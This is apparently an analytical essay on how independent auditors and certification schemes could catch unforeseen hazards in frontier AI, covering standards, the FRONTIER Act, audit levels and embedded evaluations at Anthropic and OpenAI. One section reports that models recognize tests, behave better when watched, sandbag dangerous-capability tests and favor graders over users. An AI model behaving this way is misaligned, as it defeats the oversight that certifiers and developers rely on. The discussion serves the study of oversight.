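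A company that wanted to pass without making its system safer would persuade the authority to accept a narrow range of inputs, or train the system on material like the test. Some carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the side of the car that the insurers' institute crash-tested.

### Management processes

A duty to look for hazards can, at least in principle, cover hazards that nobody has listed. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own program, which requires managers to assess what accidents could happen at their plant, write an emergency plan, train staff and decide how to inform the neighbors. The trade association doesn't need to know which chemical is in which tank, because the managers who do know must make the assessment.

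The best-known statistical evidence that such duties work comes from American pollution laws. During the 1990s, 14 states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and make their own plans for reducing risk. The states did not tell them how much to cut or how. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those subject to such laws with those that were not. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more. This advantage seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Perhaps the plants had made the cheap improvements by then, or planning had become routine.

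This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns known hazards, because the plants reported their releases to a federal inventory that lists chemicals by name. Planning helped managers find new ways to reduce pollutants already on a list, which doesn't show that it would help them identify unlisted ones. The plants also supplied the release figures themselves, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* cautions that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. It would be even harder to tell whether a plan had achieved anything for a hazard with no inventory and no figures.

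A management process is the easiest standard to satisfy on paper, because it mostly produces documents. A company can hold the meetings and file the risk register without anyone raising an awkward subject. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while operators complied with the formal procedures. A certifier who checks only that the procedures exist would miss this, so the certifier also has to ask what the process has found. If a frontier developer's risk register has gained no entries in a year, the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked very hard for new risks.

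### Safety cases

In a safety case, the company makes a claim, for instance that a model gives no significant help to someone building a biological weapon. It divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, and the certifier looks for flaws in the argument. This helps with unlisted hazards because the company has to show that the system is safe. Unlike with a checklist, the certifier can reject a case because its search for hazards was weak, without having to name a hazard that the search missed.

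The most thorough account of a safety case going wrong is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on an air duct that was very hot. The danger came from the aircraft's original design and from changes engineers had made decades earlier.

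The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced a safety case for the aircraft with a team at the defense ministry between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that they had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry, which accepted the work as complete. He considered the safety case the best chance to prevent the accident.

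The people involved could have foreseen a fire in that part of the aircraft. They had the right form of standard and the relevant facts, but they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about a model that has been in use for a year without a disaster. Kierans and colleagues suggest that better catalogs of AI risks are making it easier to borrow safety cases from the nuclear industry. That is probably true, but a safety case that takes its hazards from a catalog will miss any hazard the catalog leaves out.

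Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written mainly by people who know the aircraft, not by outside consultants. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. An AI scheme could also bar certifiers from issuing a certificate while a serious hazard is still open. Such a rule would have given someone a reason to read the Nimrod documents, which recorded the unfinished work.

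### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known certifiable standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in 2023. It applies to any organization that develops, provides or uses AI. A certificate means that the organization has a working system for managing AI, but not that a particular model passed a test. The standard also sets no maximum level of risk.

Several clauses apply to new hazards. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment but ties it to the organization's own objectives for AI, so a company could leave out a harm to outsiders that doesn't threaten those objectives. Clause 6.1.4 is much more useful because it requires the company to assess what a system could do to individuals, groups and societies, considering both its intended use and "foreseeable misuse". Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require the company to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when there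 is a significant change. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code should count as a significant change, though a company might well not recognize it as one because it is so narrow.

Clause 9.1 requires monitoring, but the organization decides what to monitor. Clause 10.2 covers corrective action for a "nonconformity", which means a failure to meet a requirement. A new kind of harm may break no requirement, in which case the clause would not apply. An annex adds 38 controls, including a way for staff to report concerns, but the organization may leave out controls if it explains why.

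A diligent company would read clause 6.1.4 as requiring a search for unlisted harms to other people, but a careless one could satisfy it with a short document about predictable misuse. Whether that document passes depends on how far the certifier is willing to dispute the quality of the assessment. The certifier has little basis for objecting, because the standard doesn't say how thorough the search has to be or who should do it.

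### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is closer to a product standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that pairs its certificate with insurance, launched it in 2025. The standard applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many are specific. For example, a company must limit which tools its agent can call, keep logs of what the agent does, and have a written plan for responding to harmful output from the agent.

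The standard first requires a risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm that the agent might cause in its particular use. The company tests the agent before release and monitors it afterwards. Every few months, outside testers also try to provoke harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe actions. Those tests could well have caught the insecure-code models, because a tester who samples enough ordinary conversations can find harmful answers without a theory of what caused them.

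However, the taxonomy guides much of this work. If the company leaves out a category, its tests and monitoring will probably leave it out too, and the company can formally pass by writing a taxonomy that matches what it already tests. The standard's publisher partly addresses this by revising the standard every quarter, whereas ISO/IEC standards usually go years between editions. Frequent revision lets a lesson from one customer's agent reach all the others, but only after the hazard has appeared somewhere. The requirements on catastrophic misuse also mostly concern well-known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

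### Certifying a developer against its own framework

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which say what abilities in a model would worry them and how they would respond. A certifier can check whether a developer follows its framework or whether the framework is itself good. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, uses both approaches. LegiScan listed it in September as pending in committee.

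A "large" developer, one with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares this to glancing at a student's essay to see that it is complete and on topic, which is much quicker than judging whether its argument is sound. Only "very large" developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and practices are adequate. About five companies meet those thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

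The compliance audit does almost nothing about new hazards. The framework must explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds and tests models against them, how it uses outside assessors, and what would prompt it to update the document. The developer must review the framework every year but has to change it only if the developer decides a change is appropriate. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and may recommend better ways of complying, but the bill does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework has missed a hazard.

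It may even discourage ambitious commitments. A developer that promises to investigate every strange behavior in its models gives the auditor hundreds of chances to find a breach, compared with four if it promises only to test for four well-known dangers. The bill limits this problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them annually, and by requiring a developer that significantly changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. The minimum requirements matter more, because a requirement to search for unlisted hazards would apply to everyone, and no developer would be penalized for volunteering.

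The IVO's job is broader. It must assess both the developer's "risk-monitoring" and its handling of "detected risks", including for models the developer uses only internally. The term "risk-monitoring" would let an IVO object that a developer isn't looking hard enough for risks. Which risks the developer should look for depends on the bill's definitions.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe

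Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
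- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The opening phrase already appears in California's law on frontier AI, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack.

The word "foreseeable" is the obvious difficulty, because the definition doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk, or how clearly. On a narrow reading, a developer that never looked for a danger could claim it was unforeseeable. A broader reading would follow negligence law, where courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A new trick that gets a model to help with a nerve agent would then count as foreseeable, because everyone can foresee that people will try. The last item on the list, "evading control",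 is also broad because it describes a result, which could have causes nobody has thought of. The definition therefore covers familiar hazards in new forms reasonably well.

The definition leaves out other harms too. It requires a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to thousands of separate suicides would not qualify. An AI system managing a power grid could make a mistake that causes a winter blackout and kills hundreds of people. That also seems to fall outside the definition, because the system would not have helped with a weapon, done anything resembling a crime or escaped human control. Political manipulation on any scale seems to be excluded as well. A crash in share prices doesn't count as property damage, because the bill excludes the lost value of equity. None of these examples is especially unusual. An IVO that discovered such a danger could mention it to the developer,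 but its formal assessment would not cover it.

Then there is the amount of risk that the bill would accept. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this the benchmark for IVO assessment. The bill gives no formula, but the natural way to write the test is

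*B* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*L*ₖ,

where *B* is the expected benefit, and each foreseeable catastrophe has a probability *p* and a loss *L*. An unforeseen catastrophe has no term in the sum. In practice this treats its probability as zero, however large the loss would be. The benefits have no such handicap, since developers are good at anticipating those.

The test also tolerates more danger from a more valuable model. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and an IVO thinks there is a 10% chance that it will contribute to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Drug regulators also reasonably weigh benefits against risks, but they have trial data for both, and the patient who takes the drug usually gets the benefit as well as the risk. Under Levy and Perl's certificate, by contrast, a public authority fixes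 the acceptable failure rate in advance, and a profitable system gets no extra allowance.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the developer makes the first judgment about whether the benefits justify a release, even though it has strong reasons to release. An IVO would review that judgment at the largest companies, but it would need an estimate of the benefits, and most of the information about them would come from the developer.

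None of this applies to models below the computing threshold. The bill counts the computing power used for both the main training run and later training, which solves the problem Ball noticed in earlier laws. But the official in charge could only raise the threshold. King supports the bill but points out that the official should be able to lower the threshold if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

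### Keeping the methods current

The bill's supporters emphasize its procedures more than its definitions. Fathom praises it for not fixing any testing method in law, and King thinks its flexibility is its greatest virtue. An organization that wants an IVO license would have to explain how its methods will "keep pace" with changes in frontier AI, and the government would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" led an IVO to decide that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

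These duties bring back some of the dangers that a standard limited to "foreseeable" ones would exclude, because what people can foresee depends on how they look. If an IVO with better tests finds that a model can do something alarming, the danger is foreseeable from then on for that developer, and probably for its rivals. An IVO that stopped improving its tests would risk its license, so it has a reason to keep widening the range of dangers that count as foreseeable. ISO/IEC 42001 puts no comparable pressure on certifiers.

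But the duty covers only the IVOs' methods, which must stay good enough to verify "acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk". The risks they must look for still depend on the requirements about a single incident, 50 victims and the listed kinds of conduct, which stay the same until Congress changes them. An IVO could have excellent, up-to-date methods and still have no duty to examine the power grid or the suicides.

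The bill's rules on incidents are broader. As the Canary Institute's commentary notes, developers would have to report some events that have hurt nobody, such as the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The government might therefore learn of a strange event before anyone could say what kind of catastrophe it might lead to. The same approach would work for certification. Congress could keep the present test for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and separately require each IVO to search for serious harms outside the definition and report what it finds. ISO/IEC 42001's clause on harm to individuals, groups and societies would be a reasonable starting point for the wording if its limit to misuse the company can foresee were removed.

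## Examining the developer and its systems

Even with a good standard, the certifier has to find out what the developer and its models do. Brundage and colleagues describe a procedure that borrows heavily from financial auditing. The auditor settles the scope, gets access to the company, tests its systems and reviews how its staff make decisions. It then drafts its findings, gives the company a chance to correct errors, and publishes a report or a summary. When they wrote in January 2026, nobody had examined a frontier developer this thoroughly. Since then, a few outside groups have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and their experience shows which steps are hardest.

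### Settling the scope

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. To check for gaps, they compared this list with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. The check is sensible, but it can only reveal gaps where something has already gone wrong. The list is broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, but it deliberately leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

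The auditor also has to decide which parts of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where accurate findings about one part of a company give a wrong picture of the whole. A developer may guard its public model well while its staff use a riskier one internally. It may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them piece by piece inside a larger program. And if thieves can copy a model's weights from a poorly secured training cluster, they can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. A new hazard could arise in any of these places, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope partway through an audit.

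### Getting access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model prompts and read the answers, much as a customer does. Gray-box access also covers some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and some had less than a week with a model before its release.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see much more than the model on sale. Auditors need a version without safeguards to learn how bad things would be if the safeguards failed. They also need incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions, and an account of how the company used its computing power, since a large unexplained use might mean an undisclosed model. The incident reports may be the most valuable of these for unlisted harms, because they can include events that fit no category.

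Developers have good reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, because a careless auditor could leak trade secrets or make a model easier to steal. Auditors may therefore have to work on the company's premises and devices, with only some of the team seeing the most sensitive material. The company must also be kept from watching the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors plant recognizable data in their tests so that they can later detect whether a developer has trained a model on them.

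Under one proposal, auditors would draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This rule is especially important for unforeseen harms, because auditors who don't yet know what they are looking for can't easily prove that they need a particular document.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much the auditor checked and how much it accepted from the company without checking. The cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

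| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, mostly from outside, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | That its samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
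| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Hardly anything, except that nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

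Levels 1 and 2 are better at catching mistakes and negligence than at catching fraud. At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Level 4 is for extreme cases, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

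In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 1 to be the highest that anyone had achieved. Fortune (2026) compared level 1 to the outside testing that developers already used. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments began soon.

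It is hard to prove that an audit has missed nothing, because a small act, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave little trace. Auditors also need the information that companies most want to protect. Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but the methods are still too inefficient for use at scale. Tests that keep both sides' secrets had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use. The auditor would also have to watch continuously, because a developer can change a system almost instantly. There is no agreement on which changes are big enough to matter.

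The four levels grade how far the auditor depends on the company's honesty and competence, not how well anyone understands the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a level 3 audit could miss weaknesses shared across the industry, such as unknown flaws in the best methods for making models behave. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, an honest developer could have passed at a high level with a model that had it. Higher levels should still help somewhat, because an auditor who spends years in a company and is allowed to look anywhere has more chances to notice something odd.

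### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done much of this work so far. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. According to AINews, Anthropic's safety policy now requires a risk report every three to six months and, under certain conditions, an outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a month-long pilot on the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

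METR examined Anthropic much more deeply from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team had company equipment and desks.

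METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This matters to a certifier because the faster a developer improves its models, the more likely unforeseen abilities are to appear between audits. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

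The access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. The public wording wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

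This examination resembles a level 2 audit in its length and its use of documents and interviews, and it came a few months later than Brundage and colleagues had forecast for level 2. But it concerned only one question, whereas a full level 2 audit would also test the company's systems and verify most of its safety case.

OpenAI's program is more limited. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. According to Transluce's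 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will see some of the company's tests and a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what they want to learn: whether training rewards models for undermining oversight, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. This is close to an open-ended search. But in early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)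 reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a finding.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it may satisfy a weaker commitment to outside evaluation that OpenAI and other companies made in an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reported on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of the pilots comes close to level 3, at which an auditor would stay for years and could examine anything it chose.

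### What clean tests can rule out

An auditor typically repeats some of the developer's tests, runs its own private tests, and attacks the system to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors commit to their questions and pass marks before seeing results, so that nobody can explain away a failure. They also recommend loosely structured attacks, which can reveal failures that planned tests would miss.

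Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a certifier picks 3,000 sessions at random from the way people really use a model, and none of them goes wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of so clean a result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest rate the certifier cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

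The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call the shortcut the "rule of three". If people hold 100 million sessions a day with the model, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean trials can't show that. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the certifier would need about 300 million clean trials.

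A rate of 0.1% may be good enough for minor failures, but it plainly isn't for help with a biological weapon, so the certifier has to test for that danger directly and examine the safeguards against it.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A second calculation comes closer to measuring unanticipated risk. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. Suppose a certifier runs 10,000 random sessions and sorts the failures into kinds. Some kinds turn up repeatedly, and 12 turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen is

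(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials) = 12/10,000 = 0.12%.

This works because each test session can be treated as if it were new and compared with the other 9,999. Twelve of the sessions showed a kind of failure that appeared in none of the others, so a new session should show a previously unseen kind of failure about 12 times in 10,000. At 100 million sessions a day, that is about 120,000 sessions a day with a kind of failure that never appeared in the tests.

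A certifier could use this number to decide when to stop testing, and a standard could require it to fall below some limit. Unlike with a checklist, the developer would get no credit for fixing only the listed problems. But 12 is a small count that could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are, and one of them might be catastrophic. It depends on how failures are sorted, so a developer could reduce the number of one-off kinds by arguing for broader categories. As with Levy and Perl's certificate, it counts only what the certifier recognizes as a failure.

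### Tests that don't resemble use

Both calculations assume that the trials are random samples of real use. Suppose that 1% of real sessions are long tasks in which the model works alone for hours, that 5% of these go wrong, and that the certifier tested only short conversations. With 100 million sessions a day, 50,000 would fail every day. The 3,000 trials would show no failures, and the failures specific to long tasks would not appear among the 12 one-off kinds. Testing more short conversations would make the certifier more confident in its estimate without correcting it.

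People also use a model differently after release, as they find new things to do with it. Attackers make failure rates estimated from tests even less reliable, because they deliberately look for failures and repeat the attacks that work. The best remedy is to draw tests from records of actual use and keep doing so after release, which requires the developer's cooperation and some protection for users' privacy.

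### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests because engineers had written software for that purpose, but a language model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

By 2026 this was a practical problem for auditors. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The two also found that, as one kind of training continues, models can increasingly favor what a grader would prefer over what the user asked for. In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR generally agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR was concerned that models' awareness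 of testing might weaken the company's assessments and that some misaligned behavior might have gone undetected.

This undermines both calculations, because a trial no longer represents a real session even if the user's words are identical. The errors also tend to favor the developer. A model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills will look less capable. A certificate based on such tests would show only that the model behaves well when a situation looks like a test.

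A model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so a certifier shouldn't refuse a certificate because of awareness alone. But the certifier should find out how much the model's behavior changes, and compare test results with records of ordinary use. Apollo's plan to study how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them is promising for this reason. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI was probably at least a few months away from being able to make very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit, but auditors can no longer count on having that time.

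### Records and interviews

While some auditors test the models, others check whether the company follows its own rules. They compare release checklists and records of decisions with the written policy, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how decisions are made in practice.

Interviews may be the cheapest way to find a hazard that nobody has listed. Engineers often notice strange behavior long before anyone has a category for it, and an auditor can ask what a model has done lately that surprised them. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI's protocol also includes discussions with employees. But an auditor who holds fifteen interviews hears from only a small fraction of a large company's staff, and employees may hesitate to embarrass their employer. For the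 highest assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting concealment.

### Findings and the right of reply

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor's report to give its scope, anything it left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. This is much more informative than the single score that Jensen Farms' distributor relied on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A simple pass would have left out the second conclusion, which is more useful to anyone worried about future risks.

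The developer can then correct factual errors, add evidence and respond to the draft conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record these replies and an arbitrator to settle disputes that the two sides can't resolve. In practice, the developer may also revise its own documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February version and a revised March version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for part of a broader risk report. It is good when an examination improves what it examines, but if only the final version were published, readers wouldn't learn what was wrong with the first.

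A developer can also use its reply to keep material out of the report. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison showed how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR removed it, disclosed the removal, and did not change its conclusions. One such edit does little harm, but a certifier that agreed to many could end up hiding how the developer responds to criticism.

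### What the public gets to read

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a cut is justified.

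Even on these terms, the public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

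OpenAI's terms with Transluce are stricter in one respect. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a new hazard in such a model, other developers and their auditors would not hear about it from Transluce. In some cases, Brundage and colleagues recommend also sending full reports to a public authority, which would partly solve this problem without giving secrets to competitors.

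### Europe's audits of systemic risk

Private auditors already judge open-ended risks on a large scale under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Article 34 names broad groups of risk, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, but each company must identify the specific risks of its own service.

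Article 37 requires these companies to hire an independent auditor, at their own expense, at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. They were most useful on precise duties, such as telling users why a platform has removed a post, where auditors could check samples and report failures. On systemic risk, auditors tended to check whether a company had carried out and documented an assessment, and said much less about whether the assessment had overlooked something. Some auditors also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating,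 so the reports left out some of the answers the public had most reason to want.

Critics had expected some of this. In *Taming the Few* (2021), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that platforms might capture the auditors who depended on them. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push platforms toward whatever is easy to standardize and count. The auditors were also working before anyone had established what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like.

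Article 37 entitles auditors to all relevant data and premises and to answers to their questions, which is a broader right than Transluce has at OpenAI. Lack of access is therefore a poor explanation for the audits' weakness on systemic risk. The auditors lacked a way to tell a thorough search for risks from a superficial one, which is also the weakness of ISO/IEC 42001. An AI certifier with excellent access could partly get around this problem by doing its own search and comparing the results.

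## Choosing and paying the certifier

A certifier with good access also needs a reason to report what it finds. In most schemes, the company being certified chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that reports problems may lose a customer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law and AI) calls this a key flaw in current plans for IVOs. Developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 (which failed this year), and a pilot program that Connecticut enacted in the spring of 2026. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead.

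Frontier AI has partly avoided the problem so far because developers have not paid for all the examinations. METR, for example, took no payment for its work at Anthropic. But donations raise questions too. According to Fortune, the funders of AVERI, the nonprofit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, include Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certificates together with insurance. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Relying on donors is still better than relying on a developer that can withhold its fee after an unwelcome finding. However, donors may not want to pay for a thorough examination of every developer every year, and a compulsory scheme would need steadier funding.

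### A condition for honesty

Suppose a certifier makes a profit of *π* a year and would lose all its future business if the public learned that it had knowingly passed an unsafe company. A discount factor, *δ*, converts future money into today's money. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. The certifier's future business is then worth

*V* = *δπ* + *δ*²*π* + *δ*³*π* + … = *δπ*/(1 − *δ*).

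With a profit of $1 million a year and a discount factor of 0.9, *V* is $9 million. Let *G* be the gain from one false pass and *c* the chance that somebody exposes it. A certifier that cares only about money stays honest if

*G* ≤ *cV*.

A 50% chance of exposure deters false passes worth up to $4.5 million, but a 5% chance deters only those worth up to $450,000.

Keeping a client may be enough reason to cheat, even without a bribe. Suppose one client provides a share *s* of the certifier's profits and will leave for good if it fails. A false pass is then worth *sV*, and the condition becomes *s* ≤ *c*, so the certifier has a reason to cheat for any client whose share of its profits is larger than the chance of exposure. A certifier with 100 equal clients has no reason to cheat to keep one of them if that chance is at least 1%. But the FRONTIER Act would require only about five companies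 to hire an IVO. If one IVO served all five equally, each would be worth $1.8 million to it, and the chance of exposure would have to be at least 20% to keep it honest. An IVO with a single client would stay honest only if exposure were certain.

### Why reputation is weakest for unforeseen harms

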